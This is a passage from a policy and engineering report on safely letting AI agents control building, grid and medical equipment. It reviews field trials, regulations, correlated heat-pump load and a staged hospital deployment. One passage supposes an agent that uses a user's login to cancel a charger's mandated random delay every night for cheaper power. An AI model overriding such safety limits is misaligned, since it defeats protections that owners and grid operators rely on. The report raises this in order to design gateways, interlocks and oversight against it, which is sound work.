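Facility managers could tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. An owner should expect similar problems when turning a caretaker's experience into safe operating limits, and should allow time to test them on the existing controller before an agent takes over.

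These trials provide little evidence about rare accidents. The agent controlled each site for half of three months, or about 1,100 hours. By the earlier rule of thumb, even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, the trial would rule out only failure rates above about one per 370 hours.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Few learned controllers are tested in real buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings included such a test. In homes, published field experiments totaled just 43 days before *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), which tested two controllers in an occupied house in Indiana.

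Two controllers each adjusted a heat pump's thermostat for a month. One used reinforcement learning and the other *model predictive control*, an established method that plans ahead using a model of the house. Compared with a constant setpoint, the learning controller saved 20.9% of the heating energy and the established method 18.1%. The 95% confidence intervals, 2.6% to 38.3% and 4.4% to 30.9%, overlap so much that the trial can't show which saves more. The learning controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. But installing the learning controller in another house would take about a third less engineering work.

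The language-model trial with the 47.9% saving took place in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, with about 19 people present on an average day. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose temperatures for seven heating and cooling units every two hours. They ran the model ten times for each decision and used the most common answer. Occupants also rated their comfort higher than under the ordinary controls.

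In the trial, the permitted range of 18 to 26 °C appeared only in the model's instructions, so nothing enforced it automatically. Human operators checked the settings, and the design let occupants apply them at the thermostats. Neubauer and colleagues classify the trial as closed-loop control, but because people checked each setting, it provides little evidence about how an agent would perform unsupervised. Without feedback from the occupants, the version that saved the most could switch off units where people were working.

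| Trial | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Two commercial sites | 9% and 13% | A conventional controller tuned for the trial |
| House in Indiana | 20.9% | A constant setpoint |
| Office in Yokohama | 47.9% | A constant 23 °C in automatic mode |

The savings are larger where the comparison is weaker, so they don't show that language models save more energy than older methods. Even in the house, a method without reinforcement learning achieved most of the benefit. The Yokohama figure also comes from a short test. The seven and a half weeks include a 16-day gap, and the remaining time was split among three ways of controlling the office.

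None of the language-model control prototypes that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed had a formal layer of constraints between the model and the equipment. Newer designs such as *ThermoLLM* check each setpoint and have a fallback, but only in simulation. The older commercial cooling trials are therefore still the better example for an owner to follow, because the building's own control system could override any command.

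## How do the three sets of rules compare, and what do they leave out?

The US rules for insulin pumps come closest to certifying a device for control by an unknown agent, because they list what the pump must do no matter which company made the controller. But the controller needs its own clearance, so it is never unknown. The rules for industry, medicine and buildings share three gaps. They are poorly suited to an agent with no fixed purpose, they rarely detect a change in the agent's model, and they assess devices one at a time, although many devices that are each safe can cause harm together.

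### The regimes side by side

| | Industrial control and machinery | Medical devices (US) | Building automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the assessment | A component, an installed safety function or a machine | A product for a stated use | A control function or a fire safety product |
| Who judges | The manufacturer or owner, with an outside body in some cases | The FDA | Test laboratories and local inspectors |
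| Outside controller | Connecting it must not make the machine dangerous | The pump authenticates it and keeps treatment safe without it | It may run ordinary functions but not protective ones |
| Change to the assessed software | New assessment if the modification is substantial | New submission for a significant change, unless an approved plan covers it | A fire listing covers only certain releases |
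| After release | The owner tests safety functions and counts demands | The manufacturer handles complaints, investigates accidents and recalls products | Periodic tests of boilers and smoke control |

A component's certificate and a smoke control listing each cover only part of an installation. The FDA considers the broadest evidence, including clinical results, but only for one stated use.

Medicine also has the best monitoring after release. When Tandem's phone app drained the batteries of insulin pumps, 224 injury reports accumulated within about two months and led to a recall. Suppose an agent's bad setpoints keep tripping the high limits of boilers in 50 buildings. Nobody is hurt, each caretaker resets the boiler, and none of the building rules would bring the 50 cases together.

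### What it would cost to copy the insulin pump rules

The Machinery Regulation is broader than the pump rules because it covers any device connected to a machine. But it states the goal in general terms, while the pump rules list specific properties such as confirmed delivery and a safe response to lost contact. Anyone who wanted a certificate for agent control could start from that list.

Each type of device would need its own version, because a preset insulin rate doesn't help define the safe state of a reactor. The testing cost per device would then depend on how many the manufacturer sells. If an assessment cost €400,000, it would add €8 to the cost of each of 50,000 heat pumps, but €20,000 to each of 20 custom-built reactors.

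Removing the requirement for a cleared controller would be harder, because the device would then have to stay safe under any sequence of commands within its limits. No useful insulin pump could meet this standard, because a dose within its limits can still be fatal. Most heat pumps could, since nearly any sequence of temperature targets between 16 and 23 °C is tolerable in an ordinary home. Certifying a device for use by unknown agents is therefore realistic mainly when its worst permitted command does little harm.

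A government can also regulate the controllers. Britain plans to license companies that remotely control home appliances such as car chargers and heat pumps. According to DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), a notice from the British energy department, compliance could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue. The department says this figure is uncertain because few companies felt able to estimate the cost.

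### An agent without an intended use

A manufacturer can describe the purpose of an insulin controller in one sentence. A general-purpose agent may answer emails and then adjust a boiler, a use its provider may never have mentioned. The person who connects the agent to the boiler then decides what the agent is for, and probably knows less about the model than anyone else involved.

European law on AI also relies heavily on purpose, as in its definition of a safety component. Supervision also depends on who built the agent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusively supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That rule doesn't apply to an agent that another company builds on the same model, even if the two agents behave identically.

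The way around this problem is to state the purpose in terms of the commands the device accepts. A heat pump's certificate could cover "targets between 16 and 23 °C, at most four changes an hour, from any controller". The assessor would not need a description of the agent, and the heat pump would reject any command outside those limits. Someone still has to decide whether 16 °C is warm enough for a frail tenant, and that depends on the home rather than the heat pump.

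### A model that changes unnoticed

If the provider of a cloud model replaces it, the machine, boiler or pump stays as the assessor saw it. The machine's record of software changes would not include the update, because the new model runs on someone else's server. A BACnet certificate would stay valid, because it identifies the connected computer. Only the medical rules would clearly cover the change, because they would treat the agent as a regulated controller, and its maker would have to know about the update.

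Orrick notes that under the AI Act, many high-risk systems on the EU market before 2 December 2027 have to meet the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. It may be hard to judge whether a routine model update is a substantial modification, and a device manufacturer can't make that judgment if it doesn't know about the update.

An owner can require the agent to send its model version with every command, and have the gateway restrict the agent to giving advice whenever the version changes. This depends on the reported version being accurate and complete. New instructions, tools or stored notes can also change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same.

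The device can also monitor the agent's behaviour for changes. Suppose its interface normally refuses one command in 100. If refusals are independent, the chance of five or more in the next 100 commands is about one in 300, so five refusals are a good reason to suspend the agent. With a command every 15 minutes, the check takes about a day. The check would not detect a new model that behaves normally until a rare emergency, so the device still needs limits that hold for any model.

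A provider usually updates its model for many customers at once. If the new version has a behavioral flaw, thousands of devices may get it on the same night.

### 100,000 heat pumps

Suppose agents built on one model run the heat pumps in 100,000 homes, and each heat pump draws 3 kW. The agents all read the same electricity prices and work out that heating gets cheaper at midnight. If every heat pump is off at 11:59 and on at 12:00, demand rises by

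100,000 × 3 kW = 300 MW

No heat pump has broken a limit, and every home is comfortable. But extra demand slows the grid's generators, and the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

df/dt = ΔP × f / (2E)

where ΔP is the sudden extra demand, f the normal frequency and E the energy stored in the spinning generators. On a 50 Hz grid with 120,000 megajoules of stored energy, 300 MW lowers the frequency by 0.06 Hz a second. A national grid's automatic reserves can deal with that. A million heat pumps would lower it by 0.6 Hz a second, and European grids begin to disconnect customers automatically after a fall of roughly 1 Hz.

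The trouble could start much sooner in a single street. Suppose 150 homes share a transformer that can supply 500 kW. If a third of their heat pumps run at any moment, they draw 150 kW. If all of them run together, they draw 450 kW, which leaves 50 kW for all the homes' ovens, kettles and car chargers.

### The data centres that left the grid

Something similar has already happened with data centres, without any AI agents in control. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* how about 1,500 MW of data centre load disappeared on 10 July 2024.

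A lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line, then tried several times to reconnect it, which is normal because many faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. Within 82 seconds, the voltage nearby dropped six times to between 25% and 40% of normal, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

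Data centres switch to batteries or generators when the voltage drops. Many also count the drops and typically stay on backup power after three within a minute, until someone reconnects them by hand. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid, and it didn't return for hours.

The utility's equipment disconnected none of this load. The data centres protected their computers as intended, and the line's protection cleared every fault correctly. The frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 Hz, but the voltage rose to 7% above normal and operators had to bring it down.

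A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of data centre load disconnected from the grid in Virginia after a single fault. According to PJM, which operates the grid there, the protective disconnections at some sites raised the voltage, and the high voltage then triggered protective disconnections at others.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites reacted in the same way. Agents built on the same model would share this weakness, and they might also share behaviours that nobody chose or wrote down.

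### Accidents in which no component fails

Traditional safety analysis looks for parts that can break and estimates how often they will. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that new technology has changed how accidents happen and that engineers need a model based on systems theory. In this model, safety is a control problem. An accident can happen even if every part works as designed, because nothing enforces a limit on how the parts behave together.

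One of Leveson's examples is an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which help slow a plane on the runway, while the plane was in the air. When the wheels slid on the wet runway, a situation the designers hadn't foreseen, the software followed its specification and treated the plane as still flying. The pilots couldn't use the reversers in time, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

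With STPA, an analysis method based on this model, engineers consider four ways each command in a system could be unsafe. For the heat pumps, the results might look like this.

| How control can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary command | No one tells the heat pumps to start at different times |
| Someone gives a harmful command | An agent starts every heat pump in a street with a full transformer |
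| A command comes at the wrong time | All the heat pumps restart in the second after a power cut |
| A command lasts too long or ends too soon | The agents pause heating for three hours, and then every home needs full power |

Inspecting one heat pump would reveal none of these problems, because the missing limit is on total demand, such as "demand in this street must stay below 500 kW", and no single heat pump measures that.

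A sceptic could fairly object that the lightning arrester did fail in 2024, and that two badly coordinated protection schemes are a design fault like any other. But one broken arrester should have disconnected only one line, and a better arrester at that spot would have left the 1,500 MW just as likely to disconnect at the next fault. A more serious weakness for certification is that the method produces a list of limits rather than a failure rate, so an assessor has no pass mark comparable to a SIL.

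### The random delay in British car chargers

Britain already has a rule that addresses the combined effect of many devices by regulating each one. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home and workplace chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their power. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable.

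If the 100,000 heat pumps each waited a random time of up to ten minutes, the sudden jump of 300 MW would become a rise of about 30 MW a minute, or 10 MW a minute with the longer delay. Power stations can increase their output at that rate. The charger needs no information about the grid or other chargers, and the delay works whatever software gave the command. An average wait of five minutes hardly matters to someone charging a car overnight. BEAMA, which represents equipment manufacturers, nevertheless wants the government to minimise the delay.

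The delay slows the rise in demand without lowering the final total. Ten minutes after midnight, all 150 heat pumps in the street are running, and the transformer is as heavily loaded as it would be without the delay. Preventing that requires a limit on the street's total demand, so somebody has to measure that total.

A government draft, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, would replace the 2021 rules and extend the delay to most heat pumps, storage heaters, electric hot-water cylinders and home batteries from 31 December 2027. In August 2026, DESNZ still expected to publish the final version later that year.

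The draft also requires an appliance to keep doing its main job when it loses its network connection, and to override any signal that would endanger people or property. This is close to a certificate for control by an unknown agent, though the draft doesn't set a numerical threshold for "endanger".

An agent could still defeat the delay by cancelling it. The draft lets users do this, and an agent with the user's login might do it every night to gain a few more minutes of cheap electricity. The delay returns at the next use, but the agent could cancel it again. A button on the appliance would be a safer way to cancel, for the same reason that a key is safer than a password for bypassing an interlock.

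The delay is also off whenever an outside company directly controls the appliance to provide services such as balancing the grid. This exception is reasonable because an appliance that waits ten minutes can't help in an emergency that lasts seconds. But it removes the protection when one company's mistake could switch the most appliances at once.

The government wants to manage that risk by regulating the companies, and DESNZ plans to require a licence from March 2028. A proposed exemption would cover any company that controls appliances only for the benefit of the appliances' owners, without trading electricity or serving the grid. A company whose agents only look for hours when electricity is cheap would probably qualify, even though its 100,000 heat pumps would affect the grid as much as a licensed company's.

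DESNZ's *Large Load Controllers* (2026) describes separate security duties for organisations that control at least 300 MW, the size of the heat-pump example. The law these duties depend on had not passed when the document appeared in June, and the department proposed giving companies until the end of 2029 to comply fully. The duties mainly protect against attackers, but the heat pumps in the example are responding to valid commands.

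Both sets of rules also count each company separately. DESNZ is considering a licence exemption for small companies, with possible thresholds of up to 35 MW, or about 10,500 heat pumps. Nine companies of that size would together control 315 MW. If all nine used the same model, their heat pumps might switch together even though each company would be too small for either set of rules. A regulator would need to know how much load depends on each model as well as on each company.

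### Is this the grid operator's task?

A heat pump manufacturer could reasonably reply that balancing the grid is the operator's job. The operator measures the total, keeps reserves and can call on power stations, while a heat pump can't detect how much power the house next door is using. Operators do this job well. After the 2026 event, PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30.

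But an operator can prepare only for changes it knows are possible. NERC reports that operators did not anticipate the 2024 loss because it depended on settings inside the customers' buildings. PJM responded to the 2026 event by working on new requirements for data centres. David Souder, who directs its system operations, said such requirements have to be in place before the load connects. Six days before that event, the US energy regulator, FERC, had ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for such loads by the end of 2026. PJM expects requirements on staying connected through disturbances to follow in 2027.

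Meeting such requirements later is expensive. Savalia lists new recorders, tests that vary the voltage by 10% while the computers are running, and design changes that take years. Savalia also says that some existing sites can't stay connected through a disturbance at all. Adding a random delay to a new heat pump takes only a few lines of software, which is a strong argument for requiring it before agents control millions of appliances.

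Savalia also wants utilities to publish the sequence their lines follow when reconnecting after a fault, because data centres can't coordinate with it otherwise. It makes sense for the operator to set and publish limits on the total, and for manufacturers to build devices that stay within their share. NERC's draft threshold for registering data centres is 20 MW at one connection point. A 3 kW heat pump falls far below that, so appliances need their own rules.

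A building has no grid operator to take on the task. An agent might control both a powerful kitchen extractor fan and an older gas boiler that draws its air from the room. Each may be safe alone, but with the windows shut, the fan can lower the air pressure enough to pull the boiler's exhaust gases, including carbon monoxide, into the room. The fan's manufacturer doesn't know about the boiler, and the boiler's inspector may never see the fan running, so the owner has to find such combinations before connecting the agent. In this case, the owner also has to install an interlock that stops the boiler when the fan is on and no fresh air can get in.

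## How would the criteria be applied to a real installation?

An owner should apply the criteria to one output at a time, because an agent that can safely control a boiler's water temperature may be dangerous if it controls an isolation room's fan. Suppose an English hospital with three gas boilers wants an agent to cut the energy used by its heating, hot water and ventilation. The agent runs in the cloud and proposes new values every 15 minutes. A gateway at the hospital checks them and passes the acceptable ones to the building management system, which already runs the equipment. The hospital and its equipment are invented, but the limits for hot water and isolation rooms are official.

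### Nine outputs and four possible decisions

*Open* means the agent may send any value the equipment already accepts. *Open with limits* means the agent may send only values within a narrower range, which the gateway enforces. *Advice only* means the agent may recommend a change but can't make it. *Closed* means the agent may not even request a change.

| Output | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
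| Office temperatures | Open | The thermostats accept only 18 to 23 °C |
| Boiler water temperature | Open with limits: 70 to 80 °C | Cooler water can't heat the hot-water stores properly |
| Heating pump speed | Open with limits: 70 to 100% | Too little flow overheats a boiler |
| Office ventilation fans | Open with limits: 40 to 100% | A carbon dioxide sensor overrides the agent if the air gets stale |
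| Stored hot water temperature | Advice only | It must not fall below 60 °C |
| Operating theatre ventilation | Advice only | Emergency surgery can start at any hour |
| Hot-water circulation pump | Closed | Slower circulation lets distant pipes cool |
| Isolation room pressure | Closed | A tiny change can reverse the airflow |
| Burner safeguards and resets | Closed | They protect people from the boiler and its controls |

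### Boilers and heating pumps

The boilers heat both the radiators and the hot-water stores. On a mild day, the radiators may need water at only 50 °C, and gas boilers usually run more efficiently with cooler water, so the agent has a good reason to lower the temperature. But the stores must be at 60 °C, and their heat exchangers need boiler water about 10 degrees hotter than that. The resulting lower limit of 70 °C rules out much of the possible saving. Adding a separate heater for the hot water could recover that saving, but improving the agent would not.

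The pump limit comes from the temperature rise through a boiler:

rise = P / (flow × c)

A 1,000 kW boiler with a flow of 12 kg a second warms the water by about 20 °C, so water that returns at 60 °C leaves at 80 °C. At half the flow, the rise is 40 °C, and if the burner didn't turn down quickly enough, the water would reach 95 °C and trip the high limit. At 70% of full flow, the water would leave at about 88 °C.

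The agent has no access to the flame monitor, the high limit or their reset buttons. *Regulation (EU) 2016/426 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the EU gas appliance law that the UK kept after Brexit, doesn't allow controlling devices to overrule safety devices. It also requires manufacturers to protect any factory settings that users and installers shouldn't change. If the hospital has a steam boiler for sterilising equipment, *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires the boiler's safety devices to be independent of other functions, unless those functions can't affect them.

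### Stored hot water

Legionella bacteria multiply in lukewarm water and can cause severe pneumonia in people who inhale droplets of that water. According to HSE's *Hot and cold water systems*, hot water should be stored at 60 °C or more, and in healthcare buildings it should reach the outlets at 55 °C within a minute. The Department of Health's *Health Technical Memorandum 04-01* (2016) adds that water should return to the store at 50 °C or more, and that thermostat settings should stay as close to 60 °C as practicable without going below it.

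This leaves an agent almost nothing to optimise. If a store has drifted up to 65 °C, lowering it to 61 °C reduces the heat it loses to a 20 °C room by about 9%, but that is a one-time adjustment a technician can make. The agent can help by detecting the drift.

The output also fails the envelope criterion. Bacteria can multiply in a lukewarm distant pipe even while the store is at 60 °C. A monitor that checks only the store's temperature would miss this, and laboratory tests take days.

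The circulation pump keeps those distant pipes hot, and the Department of Health doesn't permit hospitals to shut it down. Slowing it can also be harmful. If water leaves the store at 60 °C, the pipes lose 40 kW and the flow is 1.2 kg a second, the water reaches the last tap at about 56 °C and returns at about 52 °C. Cutting the flow by a quarter would lower these temperatures to 54.7 °C and 49.4 °C, which are both too low. If the pump uses 1 kW at its normal speed, the change would save only about 0.6 kW.

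### Isolation rooms

An isolation room for an infectious patient has slightly lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows in rather than out. NHS England's *Health Building Note 04-01 Supplement 1* (2009), updated in July 2025, recommends that the bedroom be 5 pascals (Pa) below the corridor and 10 Pa below the lobby through which staff enter. For comparison, wind can exert about 50 Pa on the outside of a building. The room also needs 10 air changes an hour. If the extract fan fails, the supply fan must stop too, because it would otherwise push contaminated air out.

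NHS England advises against rooms that can be switched between negative and positive pressure, because a wrong setting would endanger people inside and outside. An agent that controlled the fans could make any room switchable. NHS England also advises against motorised isolation dampers in the extract ducts, because some have closed by accident while the system was running.

The possible saving is small. Four 54-cubic-metre bedrooms need a total of 0.6 cubic metres of air a second. When it is 10 degrees colder outside than inside, heating that air takes about 7 kW, so even a dangerous one-fifth cut in airflow would save only 1.4 kW.

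The agent could also disturb these rooms without controlling their fans. Suppose it slows the supply fan for the corridor outside, and the corridor's pressure falls by 6 Pa. If nothing else changes, the bedroom is now 1 Pa above the corridor. Some suites have a second door, for beds, that opens directly onto the corridor, and air could leak out around it. The hospital therefore also has to prevent the agent from controlling that corridor's fans.

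### The full list of criteria

The first two questions in the table come from "How is a safe operating envelope set and enforced?", and the next two from "What makes an interlock independent of the agent?". The questions on the safe state and override come from "What is the safe state, and how does the system reach it?". Those on the interface and records come from "What must the device's interface declare and check?", and the last question comes from the heat pump example.

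| Criterion | Question | Evidence | Result at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command limits | Does something outside the agent refuse every value outside a fixed range? | Test commands just beyond each limit | Pass: the gateway refuses 69 and 81 °C for the boilers |
| Envelope | Can the equipment detect danger and respond in time, even between commands? | A calculation with measured delays and sensor errors | Boilers pass; stored hot water and isolation rooms fail |
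| Interlock independence | Does the protection work when the agent, the network and the ordinary controls don't? | Wiring diagrams and a supervised trip test | Pass: the high limit stops the burner with all three off |
| Demand rate | How often does the protection act now, and how often might the agent make it act? | Several years of trip records and the original safety calculation | Two high-limit trips in five years; a trial must show the agent's effect |
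| Safe state | What does the equipment do if the agent goes silent? | Disconnecting the agent on a cold night | Pass: after 30 minutes, the boilers follow their old weather-based schedule |
| Override | Can a person take over while the agent keeps sending commands? | A trial by the night shift | Pass: a key switch in the boiler room disconnects the gateway |
| Interface checks | Does the interface check units, sender, permission and competing users? | Wrong units, an expired login and a simultaneous command from staff | Office thermostats fail: the agent overwrites changes made by staff |
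| Records | Can someone reconstruct what the agent ordered and what the plant did? | Reconstructing one day without the agent's own account | Pass, once the hospital has a proper archive |
| Joint effects | Can permitted commands cause harm together or disturb other equipment? | Tests with several outputs at their limits at once | Pass only without the fans for the isolation rooms' corridor |

The office thermostats have no priority array, so the agent may not control them until the supplier adds one. The fault is minor in an office, but it shows that an output can fail the criteria even if it could do little harm.

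For the joint test, the hospital can try all 16 combinations of the lowest and highest permitted values for the four outputs the agent may control. The lowest boiler temperature and the lowest pump speed, for example, may each be acceptable alone but together leave the stores below 60 °C. Staff should repeat the most demanding combinations on a cold day.

The Department of Health expects hospitals to keep water records for at least five years. Setting four values every 15 minutes produces about 700,000 commands in that time. NHS England's *Health Technical Memorandum 03-01 Specialised ventilation for healthcare premises Part B* (2021) warns that a dedicated drive in the maintenance department isn't adequate for archiving. Vyas and colleagues also want each record to include the information the agent used, the checker's verdict and the outcome, which would help an investigator tell a bad decision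 from a bad measurement.

### Raising authority in stages

1. **Observe.** For a month, the agent only reads measurements and reports on them. Engineers compare its reports with the plant's own log and with hand-held thermometers. The agent can move on if it doesn't invent readings and the sensors are accurate.
2. **Advise.** For a whole heating season, the agent recommends values without being able to send them to the plant. The gateway records whether it would have accepted each one, and engineers review a sample and every refusal.
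3. **Change setpoints.** The agent first controls the office fans, then the boilers and heating pumps, at first only while engineers are on site. Office temperatures follow once the thermostats have been repaired.

By the earlier rule of thumb, 300 independent recommendations without a bad one would suggest that fewer than one in 100 is bad. The agent makes that many in just over three days, but three mild days can't test how it handles frost or a boiler failure, so the advice stage has to last a whole season. The hospital gives the agent no direct control of burners or valves, because the conventional controllers already handle them well.

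Vyas and colleagues suggest a short readiness check before each move to more realistic conditions. It covers whether people have reviewed the plant information the agent uses, whether the checker suits the task, and whether there is a documented fallback.

### Withdrawing authority

| Event | What happens immediately | What restores the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or tools | The agent may only advise | It passes a replay of recorded faults, then advises for two weeks |
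| Changed plant or a room with a new purpose | The agent may only observe the affected outputs | Staff answer all nine questions again for those outputs |
| Two high-limit trips within six months | The agent may only observe | Engineers find the cause and redo the safety calculation |
| A store below 60 °C or a hot tap below 55 °C | The boilers return to their old schedule | Staff find the cause and show that the limits prevent a repeat |
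| No valid message for 30 minutes | The boilers return to their old schedule | The connection is stable and the agent has read the current measurements |

A change in a room's use can be easy to miss when the equipment stays the same. If the hospital turns an office floor into a ward, patients will depend on the fans and thermostats that used to serve office workers. The agent's permission should therefore specify the use of each room as well as the equipment.

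The trip limit follows from the hospital's records. Two trips in five years is 0.4 a year, or 0.2 in six months. At that rate, the chance of two or more trips in a given six months is

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.018

or about one in 57. A second trip is therefore good evidence that something has changed, although it may be a failing pump rather than the agent. One trip has a chance of about 18% even without the agent, so it calls for an investigation but not necessarily a withdrawal.

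### Who signs each decision

English hospitals already have most of the people needed for these decisions. According to the Department of Health, decisions that affect the safety of the water system need the agreement of a Water Safety Group, which normally includes engineers, infection specialists and nurses. NHS England gives a Ventilation Safety Group the same role for ventilation.

The Water Safety Group should sign the boilers' lower temperature limit, since it determines whether the stores reach 60 °C. The hospital's heating engineer should sign the upper limit and the pump range. The Ventilation Safety Group should sign the fan limits and the list of closed fans. Either group may lack a member who understands language models, but NHS England allows the ventilation group to bring in outside experts.

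The *Designated Person*, a senior manager who links the engineers with the board, is the best person to sign for each increase in the agent's authority. An independent *Authorising Engineer* should review the evidence first. The chief executive or board remains accountable, because the Department of Health doesn't allow hospitals to delegate accountability. The agent's supplier provides evidence but does not sign. The Department of Health sees a possible conflict of interest when one maintenance contractor monitors another, and a supplier judging its own product has a more obvious one.

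Any engineer on duty should be able to withdraw the agent's authority at any hour without anyone else's approval, but restoring it should require the people who originally approved it.

### The case for a stricter or a looser answer

Official guidance sets the 60 °C and 5 Pa figures. The length of the trial, the acceptable number of trips and the saving needed to justify the work remain matters of opinion. Whether operating theatres should be "advice only" or "closed" is also a matter of opinion, because even good advice takes up staff time and may gradually make staff less cautious.

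A stricter hospital would only let the agent advise, because patients can't easily leave a cold or contaminated building and the boilers' old schedule already lowers the water temperature on mild days. The boilers have good protection, so the strongest argument for this limit is financial. Suppose heating costs £1 million a year, the agent would save 6%, and an engineer could save 4% by adjusting the schedule. The agent would then add £20,000 a year in savings, which may not pay for the gateway, the tests and the meetings. Luo and colleagues found larger savings over a well-tuned controller, but their trials were of commercial cooling systems in other kinds of building.

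A hospital that wanted looser limits on the agent would cite climate change. According to NHS England's *Health Technical Memorandum 03-01 Specialised ventilation for healthcare premises Part A* (2021), the health service produced about 5.4% of the country's greenhouse gases in 2019 and aims to reach net zero for its direct emissions by 2040. The isolation room guidance also allows departures from it that are at least as safe, so the hospital could argue for letting the agent reduce theatre ventilation at night. But the agent would have to know that no operation was about to start, and a switch operated by theatre staff is more reliable.

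The looser case is stronger for stored hot water if a separate thermostat always keeps the store at 60 °C or more. The agent could then only raise the temperature. There is little reason to do so with gas boilers, but if the hospital installs heat pumps, the agent could use cheap electricity at night to heat the stores to 70 °C. Valves that mix in cold water would have to protect patients from scalding. The hospital should reconsider this output when it replaces the boilers.

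During the advice stage, engineers can settle the financial argument cheaply by improving the old schedule and estimating how much more the agent's recommendations would have saved. If the difference is small, the hospital should keep the schedule and use the agent to look for faults, such as a store that has drifted to 65 °C.
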